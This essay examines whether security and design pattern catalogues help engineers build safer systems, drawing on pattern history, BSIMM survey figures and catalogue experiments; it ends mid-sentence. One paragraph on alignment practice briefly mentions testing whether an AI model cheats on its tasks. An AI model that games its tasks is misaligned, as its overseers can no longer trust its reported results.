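# Do Pattern Catalogues Change How Engineers Build Safer Systems?

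## What a pattern catalogue is and how it is meant to work

A pattern catalogue is a collection of short, structured descriptions of recurring problems in some branch of engineering. Each description, or pattern, includes a solution that has worked before, the circumstances it suits and its drawbacks. An engineer who runs into one of these problems looks up the pattern and adapts its solution to the system at hand. Software designers, security engineers, privacy specialists and builders of embedded systems (computers inside machines such as cars and medical pumps) all have their own catalogues. Many catalogues were meant to help non-specialists use what a few specialists know.

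### From buildings to software

The idea comes from architecture. In 1977 Christopher Alexander, Sara Ishikawa and Murray Silverstein published *A Pattern Language*, a book of 253 patterns ranging from the layout of regions to doorknobs. They wrote it for the people who would live in the buildings as much as for architects. They treated every pattern as a hypothesis and used asterisks to show how confident they were in each one.

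Ten years later the idea reached programming. In *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs*, Beck and Cunningham (1987) reported giving a team of application specialists five patterns for designing on-screen windows, such as Window Per Task and Short Menus, to use in a fixed order. The team did not understand in detail how their programming system handled interfaces, but after a day's practice they specified what Beck and Cunningham judged to be "very reasonable interfaces". This is thin evidence, because it comes from one team with no comparison group, and the two judges were enthusiasts. Even so, it set the hope for much of the later work.

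Patterns became mainstream through Gamma, Helm and two colleagues, whom programmers nicknamed the Gang of Four. *Design Patterns*, their 1993 conference paper, proposed patterns as a way to record experience in object-oriented design, the style of programming that builds software from units combining data with the operations on it. It included only designs that had been used in practice, most of them at least twice. In 1994 they published a book with the same main title, which set out 23 patterns under the heading "Design Pattern Catalog".

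Security patterns followed three years after the book. Yoder and Barcalow (1997), in *Architectural Patterns for Enabling Application Security*, described seven patterns after both had reworked a finished system to meet a company's security rules. Hafiz, Adamczyk and Johnson (2011), in *Growing a Pattern Language (for Security)*, report that by 2011 there were three books of security patterns, with 46, 23 and 18 entries, and several smaller collections. They had themselves compiled 12 privacy patterns, and they cite a set of 63 patterns for fault-tolerant software, which keeps working when parts of it fail.

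The number of security patterns is uncertain. Hafiz and colleagues counted 174 in the published sources and cut them to 96 by removing overlaps. *Issues Affecting Security Design Pattern Engineering* (de Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan, 2013) cites a literature review that found 409 for the years 1997 to 2010. The gap probably comes from different rules about what counts as a pattern.

### The parts of a pattern

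Pattern authors have never settled on one template. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan complain about this because different headings often hold the same content. Most templates contain the same six parts under different labels.

A pattern's name matters because designers will use it in conversation, and Gamma and colleagues expected a good name to become part of designers' working vocabulary. The pattern describes the context in which a problem arises, the problem itself, and what pattern authors call forces, the considerations that pull a designer in different directions and make the problem hard. The solution resolves these forces in one particular way. The consequences are the benefits and drawbacks of that solution, which a reader needs to know to judge when not to use the pattern. Gamma and colleagues warned that their patterns usually gain flexibility by adding complexity, so a designer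 should use one only where the flexibility is needed.

Here is a complete security pattern, condensed from Yoder and Barcalow. They use the heading "Motivation" where others write "Context", and open it with a comparison to a military base, which is easier to guard if everybody has to enter through one gate.

> *Name.* The pattern is called Single Access Point, and also Login Window, One Way In or Guard Door. *Context.* An application communicates with networks, databases and an operating system. It has to log users in and establish what each of them may do. *Problem.* A system with several entrances is hard to check for security. *Competing pressures.* Several entrances make an application easier to use in different settings, and each one can collect only the information needed there. But separate login procedures may duplicate code, and if the application consists of several smaller ones,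 all of them need protection. A single entrance may have to collect everything at once. *Solution.* The application has one entrance. Typically a login screen collects a username, a password and perhaps some settings, and passes them to a component that verifies them (Check Point, a separate pattern). The application then opens a session, which holds the user's identity and privileges. Requests to open any sub-application go through the same check. Any web, email and programming interfaces also use the shared entrance. *Consequences.* Setup happens in one place, which helps keep the application out of invalid states, and the flow of control is simpler. Users lose the convenience of several entrances. The entrance is only as secure as the steps leading up to it. *Known uses.* The pattern appears in the login programs of UNIX telnet and Windows NT, a financial modelling framework built for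 Caterpillar, and the registration program for a 1998 conference on patterns.

None of this is code, and little of it would surprise a security engineer. If it helps anyone, it helps a programmer who would otherwise have added a fourth login window.

### What a catalogue is not

Engineers pass on the same knowledge in other forms, and people often use the names loosely. The login example shows how they differ.

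| Form | What it contains | The login example | What the engineer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern catalogue | Separate patterns, usually sorted by topic | The Single Access Point entry | Notice the problem, pick the pattern, adapt and build it |
| Pattern language | Patterns with links, so that applying one leads to the next | Single Access Point, then Check Point, then Roles and Session | Choose a starting point, follow the links, build |
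| Checklist | Short items to confirm | "Does every route into the application pass the login?" | Know how to fix whatever fails |
| Standard | Requirements, often ones that an auditor can verify | "The system shall authenticate every user" | Find a design that complies |
| Code library | Working software | A login module | Install and configure it correctly |

Gamma and colleagues distinguished their patterns from code. A framework (a partly finished program for others to complete) is written in a particular programming language, while their patterns are ways of using a programming language, so a designer can reuse the idea but gets no implementation. They also said their catalogue was not a pattern language, because the patterns did not form a complete system. They thought that either object-oriented design was too young to have one or software problems might not suit pattern languages at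 all.

For a beginner, the most important distinction is between a pattern catalogue and a pattern language. Alexander's book lists its patterns in the order a designer should consider them. Beck and Cunningham did the same with their five patterns. The designer decides on the windows, divides each into panes, and only then settles what the menus do. Hafiz and colleagues began with a catalogue and tried several ways of sorting it, but concluded that even precise categories were not enough help. Categories can narrow the search to a handful of related patterns, but the reader must still work out which to use and in what order, so they drew the connections between all 96 patterns.

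### The claim about non-experts

The central claim of pattern advocates is that patterns let people without expert knowledge reuse the knowledge of experts. Gamma and colleagues write that design patterns "help a novice perform more like an expert". De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan make the same claim for security patterns, reasoning that a pattern separates conceiving a solution from applying it. An expert conceives the solution once, and then anybody who can follow the write-up can apply it.

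The argument depends on how much of the expertise is in the solution itself. Readers of a catalogue still need expertise to recognize that there is a problem and to judge which of several plausible remedies fits. Applying the solution can also take skill. In their Check Point pattern, Yoder and Barcalow suggest that programmers start with a dummy check that lets everyone through, so that real security is easy to add later. This is sensible if the programmer remembers to replace the dummy. They also warn that the finished component can be an application's weak point and that every branch of its logic needs careful checking, which is a lot to ask of a non-expert.

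Alexander (1996), who founded the pattern approach, also expressed doubts about it in *The Origins of Pattern Theory*, a speech to a conference of object-oriented programmers. He said that buildings made with his patterns had better individual features, such as daylight or entrances, and gave people more control over their surroundings, but as wholes fell far short of what he had intended. He did not believe that writing more patterns would fix this. He thought the format was useful for exchanging ideas about software, but had seen little evidence that a set of patterns would generate a coherent program. He stressed that he was an outsider to computing, and his verdict on the buildings is one man's judgement by his own demanding criteria. Still, his concern also applies to security, where protecting one part of a system does little if another part is left open to attack.

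Artificial intelligence now has a similar gap between experts and the people who build systems. Alignment practice means the methods developers use to try to make an AI system pursue what they and its users intend, and to detect when it does not, such as testing whether a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the skill is concentrated in the leading AI labs and a few specialist institutes. An ordinary machine-learning (ML) team builds or adapts systems outside those labs and has no alignment specialists. An example is a team of three people at an insurer who adapt a model to sort claims. Such teams are in a similar position to the application programmers Yoder and Barcalow had in mind in 1997, who were busy learning the customer's business and thought about security last. If catalogues worked for those programmers, they might also work for ordinary ML teams.

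### Five steps that must all succeed

A published pattern leads to a safer system in five steps: an engineer finds the catalogue, chooses a pattern that fits, and applies it correctly; the pattern makes the system safer; and somebody keeps the pattern up to date. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan reproduce a similar sequence from earlier researchers, who split the use of patterns into recognising a problem, selecting patterns, applying them and evaluating the result. That sequence leaves out finding the catalogue, and it is optimistic to assume that engineers already have patterns to select from.

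Each step can fail in its own way, and the security literature supplies an example of nearly all of them.

Engineers fail to find patterns when there is no obvious place to look. De Muijnck-Hughes and Duncan noted in 2013 that security patterns had no central repository and appeared mostly in academic papers, which many developers cannot access. Cordeiro, Vasconcelos and Correia argue in *A Catalog of Security Patterns* that organisations give up on patterns because they are scattered and unevenly described.

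Engineers struggle to choose a pattern when a catalogue contains too many. Hafiz and colleagues write, "A catalog of 96 patterns is overwhelming," and they had already tidied theirs. In the sources they merged, the pattern for authentication (verifying who a user is) appeared under five different names.

Applying a pattern fails when, for instance, the dummy check ships with the product. A team can also apply one faithfully without making the system safer. Yoder and Barcalow mention that Windows 95 had a Single Access Point, its login window, but any user could bypass it.

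A pattern catalogue can go out of date without readers noticing. One of the known uses listed for Single Access Point in 1997 is UNIX telnet, a program for logging in to a distant computer. Telnet sends passwords over the network without encryption, and administrators have long since replaced it with encrypted programs. A reader who took the 1997 examples as recommendations today would adopt an insecure program.

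Because every step depends on the ones before it, the chances multiply. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each step succeeds seven times in ten, given that the earlier ones did. Then the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one time in six. If each step succeeds half the time, the result is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, three times in a hundred. Flawless solutions, ones that always help when an engineer applies them correctly, would lift the 0.17 only to 0.24, because the other four steps stay as they were. The arithmetic also bears on how to read experiments. A researcher who hands every participant the right, current pattern has removed finding, choosing and upkeep from the chain, and would measure 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, nearly three times what the same pattern would achieve in ordinary work.

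The sum is crude because it treats each step as all or nothing, though a half-applied pattern may do some good and a misapplied one may do harm. It also leaves out the other ways people learn patterns. A programmer may pick up Single Access Point from a colleague in a code review without ever opening a catalogue. Gamma and colleagues reported this kind of benefit from their own projects, where patterns provided a shared vocabulary for discussing designs.

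Medicine has measured such losses for longer than software engineering has. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the path from research to patient as a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, from the doctor's awareness of a finding to the patient's persistence with the treatment. They report that, on average, doctors and patients routinely follow no more than a third of the recommendations in evidence-based guidelines. A survey at one hospital in Khartoum, *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, found that 92% of the doctors knew of guidelines on high blood pressure, 71% said they used them and 58% used an up-to-date version, while measured adherence was 38%. Doctors differ from programmers in training and legal exposure, so these percentages do not carry over to software, but the gap between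 knowing guidelines, claiming to use them and following them probably does.

Because of that gap, three measures need separate names. Adoption is whether engineers or organisations use a catalogue in real work, not just whether they know of it. Public-health researchers use the word similarly in RE-AIM, a framework from *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) that rates a programme on reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* explains that adoption in RE-AIM means the share of settings willing to take up a programme, and how typical those settings are. This is a lower standard than the one used here, because a setting can be willing to take up a programme without using it.

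Actual effectiveness is the quality of the resulting design or analysis, as judged by someone other than its maker. Controlled experiments on the Gang of Four patterns try to measure this. Perceived usefulness is how helpful users say a catalogue was. Users can be sincere but wrong about that. For example, a programmer who has just read a clear explanation of login security may feel much more competent and still write an insecure login.

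## How many organisations use security patterns

Researchers have counted security patterns several times, but it is harder to find out how many organisations use them. The closest thing to a census is a commercial survey of company security programmes, whose assessors ask about patterns that a firm approves or publishes in-house. Those patterns may or may not be based on a published catalogue.

### A large supply, lightly tested

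Counts of published security patterns vary so widely that the total can't be stated much more precisely than "a few hundred". In *Systematic Literature Review of Security Pattern Research*, Washizaki, Xia and colleagues write that about 500 have been proposed since the late 1990s. They counted 558 names in the papers they reviewed, but the 2021 journal version gives "more than 230". Cordeiro and colleagues, who tried to collect every pattern published up to 2021, give their starting total as 295 in one place and 407 in another, and the patterns they kept and rejected add up to 435. Earlier counts disagreed just as widely.

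Most of these patterns get little attention even from researchers. Washizaki and colleagues found that about 70% of the pattern names appeared in only one paper each. The most common pattern, role-based access control (giving people permissions according to their job), appeared in 49 of the 240 papers, while Check Point and Single Access Point, from Yoder and Barcalow's 1997 collection, appeared in 17 and 13. As Washizaki and colleagues observe, a software pattern is supposed to be something many practitioners use, so a pattern known from a single paper hardly qualifies. Some of the 70% must be duplicates, since Hafiz and colleagues had found authentication under five different names, so the true share of patterns that appear in only one paper is probably a little lower.

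The other large review is *Security Patterns*, by Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan (2018). They found 403 papers from 1997 to 2017 and analysed 274, after dropping most of those from low-ranked journals and conferences. Washizaki and colleagues searched a single database, got 484 results and kept 240, leaving out papers that only proposed a pattern. The two teams covered much the same literature with different selection criteria.

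The two studies differ on how often papers evaluate patterns, mostly because they counted differently. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan gave each paper one main topic, which was evaluation in only 8% of papers (23 in all). Another 52% dealt with writing or classifying patterns and 35% with fitting them into development methods. Washizaki and colleagues counted any evaluation, however slight, and found some in 124 of their 240 papers (51.6%). Of the 240 papers, 19.5% used a case study, 15% used a worked example, which shows only that the person who wrote the pattern can apply it, and 12.9% did not state the evaluation method.

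About ten papers (4.1%) reported experiments, for a stock of some 500 patterns. Washizaki and colleagues call stricter methods such as controlled experiments "almost non-existent", even though they had already excluded papers that only present new patterns, which nobody would expect to include an experiment. In the mapping study, about 71% of evaluations were qualitative, mostly expert opinion and empirical studies of particular cases. About a quarter were quantitative, but these include work such as model checking, in which a computer verifies that a combination of patterns keeps its formal properties, which is useful but involves no programmers.

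Most people who publish on security patterns work at universities. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan counted 791 author affiliations and found a clear academic majority, even though they classed independent research labs and consulting firms as industry. Drawing on the same study, Cordeiro and colleagues report that only about 16% of the research took place in an organisational setting. Academics write most papers on most subjects, so this figure does not support their conclusion that organisations have yet to fully adopt security patterns. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan suggest that a count of patents and commercial projects might reverse the balance. They also take the rising number of papers as a sign that security patterns are gaining acceptance, but it shows only that researchers are writing more about them.

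### What assessors find inside companies

The best source on use inside firms is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM. It began in 2008 with nine firms, and Black Duck, a company that sells application-security products and services, now runs it. The assessors interview the people responsible for a firm's software security and compare the answers with a list of activities (126 in 2023). According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a firm gets credit only for activities that cover enough of the organisation, are formal enough to be repeatable and go deep enough to manage the risk. The model records what participants do, and Gary McGraw, a co-founder, stresses in *BSIMM* that it is not a how-to guide.

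Three of the activities concern patterns directly, and the table lists them alongside some other ways of passing on security knowledge. The number of firms doing each activity comes from the fifteenth edition, BSIMM15, whose scorecard Black Duck reprints in *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The scorecard identifies activities only by code, so the wording for each comes from the previous edition.

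| Activity | Code | Firms out of 121 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a review board to approve and maintain secure design patterns | SFD3.1 | 18 | 14.9% |
| Find and publish secure design patterns from the organization | SFD3.3 | 12 | 9.9% |
| Drive analysis results into standard design patterns | AA3.2 | 8 | 6.6% |
| Require use of approved security features and frameworks | SFD3.2 | 21 | 17.4% |
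| Leverage secure-by-design components and services | SFD2.1 | 42 | 34.7% |
| Create security standards | SR1.1 | 84 | 69.4% |
| Use automated code review tools | CR1.4 | 106 | 87.6% |

In the third activity, when reviewers find a weakness in one design, the firm updates its patterns so that the next team avoids it. Some firms probably do two or all three of the pattern activities. Between 18 firms (if the groups overlap completely) and 38 (if they do not overlap at all) do at least one, so 15% to 31% of these firms have any formal pattern practice, while nearly nine in ten scan their code with a tool. A firm can buy a scanner, but a pattern board takes up its most experienced engineers' time every month, so the difference may have as much to do with staff time as with the merits of patterns.

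Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the sixteenth edition, came out in January and covers 111 organisations. Black Duck's public announcements don't include the number of firms with pattern boards. According to an unofficial spreadsheet of the results, 16 firms (14.4%) have pattern boards, 11 (9.9%) publish their own patterns and 95 (85.6%) use automated code review.

The spreadsheet can be checked indirectly against a press release by Black Duck (2026), which reports how much several other activities grew. The press release gives a 29% rise in firms that offer security expertise through open collaboration channels. In the spreadsheet, 45 of 111 firms do this, against 38 of 121 in BSIMM15, which is the same 29% rise in the share. The figures for attack intelligence, risk ranking and standardised technology stacks also agree to within about a percentage point. The figures for custom code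 review rules do not agree, with a 10% rise in the press release and a 32% rise by the spreadsheet's figures. The spreadsheet is probably a reasonably accurate copy of the official results, but its figures for pattern boards remain unconfirmed.

If they are right, formal pattern practice did not grow between the two editions. Comparing BSIMM15 with an older BSIMM list suggests the same over a longer period. BSIMM's compilers sort activities into three levels by how often assessors see them, and move an activity to a lower level when it becomes common. The pattern board and the publishing of in-house patterns were at level three, the rarest, on the older list and were still there in BSIMM15. "Control open source risk" moved from level three to level two over the same period, and 55 of the 121 firms in BSIMM15 were doing it. Government rules and well-publicised attacks pushed firms to watch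 their open-source components, but nothing comparable has pushed them towards patterns.

Black Duck is more positive. Its commentary on BSIMM16 describes more mature organisations as replacing one-size-fits-all courses with guidance given when it is needed, including secure design patterns and developer playbooks. Black Duck also lists the pattern board among five existing activities that can help firms secure AI. Both statements could be true of a small group of advanced firms while the overall share stays at about one in seven.

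OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a competing model called the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). BSIMM reports what firms do, while SAMM recommends what they should do, in three levels of maturity. For security architecture, a firm first teaches its designers basic security principles, then settles on common design patterns and shared security services, and at the third level bases its designs on reference architectures, which are worked-out blueprints for a whole type of system. A reference architecture combines many decisions that a catalogue would leave to the reader, so it takes more work to draw up but leaves less for each designer to do. Both models place patterns beyond the basics, BSIMM because few firms have them and SAMM because it recommends that firms master simpler things first.

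### How far to trust the company figures

BSIMM's participants are not a random sample of software companies. The project's founders chose the original nine for their reputation for good software security, and later participants joined because they wanted their programmes measured. An earlier list of participants, published by McGraw, Migues and West, includes Adobe, Bank of America, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Black Duck Software itself. The 111 organisations in BSIMM16 employ 223,700 developers, an average of about 2,000 each. A firm with thirty developers is unlikely to have a board for design patterns, so for software companies in general, 15% is more likely to be too high than too low.

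Comparisons between editions also need care because the set of firms changes. Black Duck added 23 firms to the data for BSIMM14 and dropped 23 others whose results were old. The total later fell from 130 to 121 and then to 111. The counts in the pattern rows could shift by two or three firms solely because of which firms left.

Black Duck also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells products to firms that want to do better on such measures. That interest seems unlikely to distort the count of pattern boards in particular, but it may well affect which firms take part.

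A more serious problem for measuring use is that BSIMM's assessors look for formal, organisation-wide practice. If a programmer at a participating bank uses a book of security patterns every week, the bank gets no credit, which is right given the survey's purpose. But a firm whose board approves forty patterns and files them where no developer looks counts as one of the 18, as long as the assessors judge the practice broad and deep enough. The assessors also don't test whether firms with boards write safer software than the rest. BSIMM therefore has evidence on adoption but none on effectiveness, and it covers only the adoption of in-house patterns, which a firm may have taken from a published catalogue, adapted from one, or written from scratch after its own failures.

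### Why use might be low

Cordeiro and colleagues blame the inconsistent way authors write patterns. Authors have used more than 50 different section headings since 1997, and many are special cases of others. For instance, "Trade-Offs" holds material that belongs under "Consequences". Engineers who consult several sources have to learn several layouts, which takes time, and organisations give up on patterns.

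Inconsistent headings probably explain less than Cordeiro and colleagues think. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan found that 64% of the 109 papers presenting new or improved patterns follow one template, from the book series *Pattern-Oriented Software Architecture*. Another 8% use the Gang of Four's similar template, 22% use a customised one and 6% use none. Programmers also put up with documentation in many formats when they need what it contains. Inconsistent headings matter much more to someone merging dozens of sources into one catalogue, as Cordeiro and colleagues were.

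Overlap looks like a more serious obstacle. Cordeiro and colleagues discarded 113 repeated patterns and found one called Authorization in four publications. The larger catalogues do not help engineers choose among the versions. One from 2006 has 46 patterns and a 2013 successor by Fernandez-Buglioni has 68, but both predate much of today's cloud computing. A 2021 catalogue of 37 patterns covers only connected devices. None of the compilers explained how they chose their patterns, so nobody else can systematically extend the catalogues or check what is missing. A firm that wants current, consistent patterns would have to assemble its own collection. Twelve of the 121 firms in BSIMM15 published patterns from their own organisation, which suggests that few think the work is worthwhile.

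Even among the patterns that passed the filter, about 36% lacked the information for a complete description. Roughly one in six had no implementation guidance, and a quarter didn't describe the solution's structure, though some patterns don't need to. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan cite another researcher's complaint that security patterns lack concrete code examples, and found that 27% of papers presenting patterns used no standard diagram notation. Cordeiro and colleagues found a pattern for keeping data confidential in outsourced services that depends on a second pattern, Hidden Storage, which nobody has published as far as they could discover.

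Tidying up a catalogue can make this problem worse. Cordeiro and colleagues wanted patterns that could be reused anywhere, so they rejected any that depended on a particular platform. One of these protects connected devices by letting them communicate only with identified partners. They agreed that it was useful, but thought its author should have written it for every setting. Somebody programming a thermostat might prefer the version about connected devices, because a more general pattern leaves more of the work to the reader.

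Washizaki and colleagues identify gaps in the research that would also put off practitioners. Only 29.5% of the 240 papers mention a vulnerability or threat, and 14 link an attack to the pattern that counters it, although a developer with a security problem usually starts from the attack. About a third mention a tool or some automation, and most of those describe a new tool the researchers built themselves. Few deal with systems already in use, which make up most of the software at many firms.

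All these explanations come from researchers who read patterns and papers. None of the studies asked firms why they had stopped using a catalogue or had never tried one. The researchers also assume that organisations would use better-written patterns. But many firms may have little need for patterns, because they can get a login system or an encrypted connection as a finished component. In BSIMM15, more than twice as many firms relied on secure-by-design components as had a pattern board. If that is the main reason firms don't use patterns, a uniform and complete catalogue would change little.

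### Whether patterns spread unnoticed

Advocates can reply that such counts miss most of the use, because patterns reach programmers through software frameworks and university courses, and programmers apply them without knowing that they have names. Somebody who sets up "editor" and "administrator" roles on a website is using role-based access control, and may never have seen the write-up. The remark by Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan about patents and commercial projects fits this argument, and they also urge teachers to include security patterns in their courses. Patterns might also reach engineers through official guidance. Cordeiro and colleagues matched their catalogue to Portugal's national cybersecurity framework and found patterns for 69.6% of its subcategories. A firm told to monitor its network could then look up how to build a firewall or an intrusion detection system. Cordeiro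 and colleagues left the question of whether the matching helps anyone comply to future work.

The solutions in security pattern catalogues are certainly widespread, but it is unclear whether the catalogues had anything to do with that. Pattern authors are supposed to record solutions that have already worked, so most of their solutions were in use before the write-up. Engineers were building firewalls, for example, before anybody described the firewall as a pattern. If a researcher searched a thousand applications and found role-based access control in 900, that would be evidence that the pattern's author had observed the industry accurately, but not that any programmer had learned it from the pattern.

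Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan propose studying active software projects and patents, which would be a start if researchers also traced where the designs came from. Frameworks are the best place to begin, because a handful of designers make choices that thousands of programmers inherit. Researchers could interview those designers and search the early design documents, discussions and code for citations or distinctive pattern names. A component called "Check Point" that passes its results to a "Session" suggests that somebody had read Yoder and Barcalow, whereas an ordinary login function could have come from anywhere.

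For further evidence, researchers could pair each solution that was written up as a pattern with one of similar age and difficulty that was not, then compare how fast the two spread after the write-up appeared. Good pairs would be hard to find, since authors tend to write up solutions that are already becoming popular. To study the teaching route, researchers could survey working developers about which patterns they know and where they learned them, including a few invented names to catch people who claim to recognise everything. It would be better still to compare graduates of courses that teach security patterns with graduates of otherwise similar courses that do not.

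If framework designers learned from pattern catalogues, the 15% figure in BSIMM badly understates the catalogues' influence, and a catalogue with a few hundred well-placed readers could be worth writing. If the designers worked things out for themselves or copied earlier products, the catalogues recorded good practice but did little to spread it.

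## How novices and experts search and choose from a catalogue

Choosing from a catalogue is usually harder for beginners than for experts. Hafiz and colleagues called 96 patterns overwhelming, and one of the tested security catalogues is about 2,500 pages long. Researchers have run several experiments on what makes the choice easier and whether a catalogue helps people who know little about security.

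### Narrowing the choice

Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen (2012), in *Does Organizing Security Patterns Focus Architectural Choices?*, asked 90 master's students to make a software architecture (the overall arrangement of a system's parts) more secure by choosing security patterns. Some students had ordinary pattern descriptions, while others had descriptions with annotations of a kind that researchers had proposed to make patterns easier to use. The annotations reduced the number of alternatives that students considered, but not the time they spent choosing. In a 2015 experiment, Yskout and colleagues separately examined whether designers who use patterns produce safer designs.

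The annotations probably removed the patterns that were easiest to reject. A student who needs a login mechanism can dismiss a pattern about backups by its title, so hiding it saves a few seconds. Students spend most of their time comparing the last two or three plausible patterns with their design, and the annotations also take time to read.

*Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016), a doctoral thesis, cites a similar result from outside security. People who modelled business processes using patterns and decision guidance found the combination time-consuming because they had to weigh more alternatives. The thesis also cites a study in which analysts did significantly better with both a catalogue of non-functional requirements (qualities a system should have, such as speed or security) and a systematic method than with either alone. So a beginner may need a procedure for using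 the catalogue at least as much as a better index.

### What experienced analysts want

*A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how people use a security catalogue. Its catalogues list threats, which are ways a system could come to harm, and controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as an access check. Using them is much like using a pattern catalogue, because the analyst has to find the right entry in a long list. But the entries are not patterns in the strict sense, since a threat entry describes a danger and points to controls without working through a solution and its drawbacks.

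The researchers began in 2013 by interviewing 20 members of the group responsible for security analysis in SESAR, a European programme to modernise air traffic management. The interviewees had an average of 17.5 years of work experience, including seven years in risk assessment. They talked in four groups of five for about half an hour, and an anthropologist sorted their remarks by topic. Labunets and colleagues expected a good catalogue to be easy to search, use the vocabulary of its field and be comprehensive.

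The interviewees' clearest concern was vocabulary. One saw no point in a superb method if analysts could not exchange the results. They also wanted clear steps and practical guidelines, but nobody explicitly mentioned how a catalogue should be organised, so the researchers counted that expectation as only partly supported. According to the thesis, only 5 of the 248 coded remarks on what makes a method succeed concerned catalogues of threats and controls, against 14 on practical guidelines. The interviewers had asked about methods in general, so the low number doesn't mean that analysts dislike catalogues, but it does suggest that they consider them secondary.

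Senior analysts wanted to use the catalogue late. One called it "an instrument to be used ex-post", after the brainstorming, to verify that the team had identified every control. The researchers therefore revised their theory and proposed that novices use a catalogue to find threats and controls they don't know, while experts use it to check for omissions and to describe their findings in standard terms. The researchers interviewed no novices. They based their account of novices on the experts' remarks and on Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan's view that the structure of security patterns suits teaching.

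The interviews also showed that "novice" can mean different things. A safety engineer with decades in air traffic may never have done a security analysis. Such engineers know what the system does and lack only security knowledge, so a catalogue seems most promising for them.

### Two catalogues for one control tower

Labunets and colleagues then ran two experiments, each lasting two days. In February 2014, 18 master's students from several European universities worked in nine pairs. In May, 15 professionals from Italian air-traffic companies, who had come for a free training course, worked alone.

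All the participants analysed a planned control tower whose controllers would sit in a distant centre and watch the airfield through cameras and other sensors. The threats therefore include both tampering with data and damage to a camera beside the runway. An expert taught everyone a risk-analysis method called SecRAM, and the researchers supplied a list of the assets to protect. The participants had to identify the threats and choose the controls.

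They used one of two catalogues, and five of the professionals had none.

| | Air-traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, which works on the safety of European air navigation | BSI, the German federal office for information security |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |
| Threats | 32, under three topics | 621, under six topics |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
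| Vocabulary | Air traffic management | General computer security |
| Links between threats and controls | Inside each entry | In a separate section |

Users of the general catalogue had a printed index of about 55 pages and could look up the full text online. The catalogues differ in length, vocabulary and layout, so a difference in results could come from any of these.

The researchers hired security experts from industry, who were not their colleagues, to grade each analysis from 1 to 5. They did not score participants by the number of threats found, because anybody can copy threats out of a catalogue. A 1 meant that the grader could not tell which threats or controls the participant had settled on. An analysis got a 2 if it was not specific to the remote tower, a 3 if it was partly related to it, and a 4 if it was specific to it. A 5 required significant threats and effective controls.

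The thesis reports the number of entries for each pair of students, and these counts support the decision to grade quality. One pair listed 145 controls and got a 4 from every grader, while another listed 16 and still averaged 3.7.

The grades mostly measure relevance, since effectiveness counts explicitly only at the top of the scale. The graders also agreed only moderately. Kendall's W was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For example, one grader gave a professional's controls the lowest mark because the participant had accepted serious risks such as radar jamming, while the other gave them a 3. Both graders expected more of professionals than of students, so grades from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

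### Students preferred the short catalogue but did no better with it

The five pairs with the air-traffic catalogue averaged 3.3 for threats, and the four with the general catalogue averaged 3.1. For controls, the air-traffic pairs averaged 3.3 and the general pairs averaged 3.6. Neither difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.50), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of catalogue had no effect.

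The students with the air-traffic catalogue rated its usefulness higher, at 3.6 against 3.1 for finding threats and 3.7 against 3.2 for controls (p = 0.02 and 0.01), although the graders saw no clear advantage in their work. A survey of users alone would have favoured the short catalogue.

The ratings are indirect evidence because the questionnaire asked about the method, SecRAM, not the catalogue. A typical item was whether SecRAM had made the student more productive in finding threats. Everyone used SecRAM, so the catalogue is a reasonable explanation for the difference. But the students answered individually after working in pairs for two days, and partners are unlikely to have formed independent opinions. The p-values for the ratings are probably too small as a result.

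The ratings for ease of use changed between publications. In *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015) reported the same kind of experiment with 18 master's students, almost certainly the same ones, and wrote that students found the air-traffic catalogue easier to use. In the 2023 paper the ratings are practically equal, at 3.5 and 3.6. Average usefulness ratings also differ slightly between the thesis and the 2023 paper. The researchers probably grouped the questions differently each time, and a result that depends on the grouping is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

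Failing to find a difference does not prove that the catalogues are equally good, so Labunets and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 0.7 of a grade. The results came close to the usual limit of p = 0.05 but did not meet it, with p = 0.06 for threats and 0.09 for controls. Their suggestion that novices could in principle pick whichever catalogue they prefer therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence.

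Every pair of students used a catalogue, so the experiment compares two kinds of help and cannot show whether either was better than none. The larger catalogue did not lead to longer answers. Pairs with the 1,444-control catalogue listed between 26 and 44 controls, while pairs with the air-traffic catalogue listed between 16 and 145. The air-traffic catalogue contains only 51 controls, so the longest lists presumably repeat those that counter several threats.

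### Security experts did better with a catalogue

For the professionals, Labunets and colleagues report these average grades:

| Group of professionals | People | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No security knowledge, no catalogue | 0 | – | – |

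Among participants with security knowledge, those who used a catalogue scored about one grade higher than those who did not (about "good", compared with below "fair"). The difference was significant for threats (p = 0.02) and for controls (p = 0.03). Yet the two groups rated the method about equally useful. The students, by contrast, had seen a benefit that did not show in their grades.

This is the study's most striking result, and it rests on nine people. The statistical test ranks them by grade and asks how often chance alone would separate the groups so neatly. There are 126 ways to choose four people out of nine. In only one of them do the four take all the top places, and in only one do they take all the bottom places. The smallest p-value that an exact two-sided test can produce is therefore

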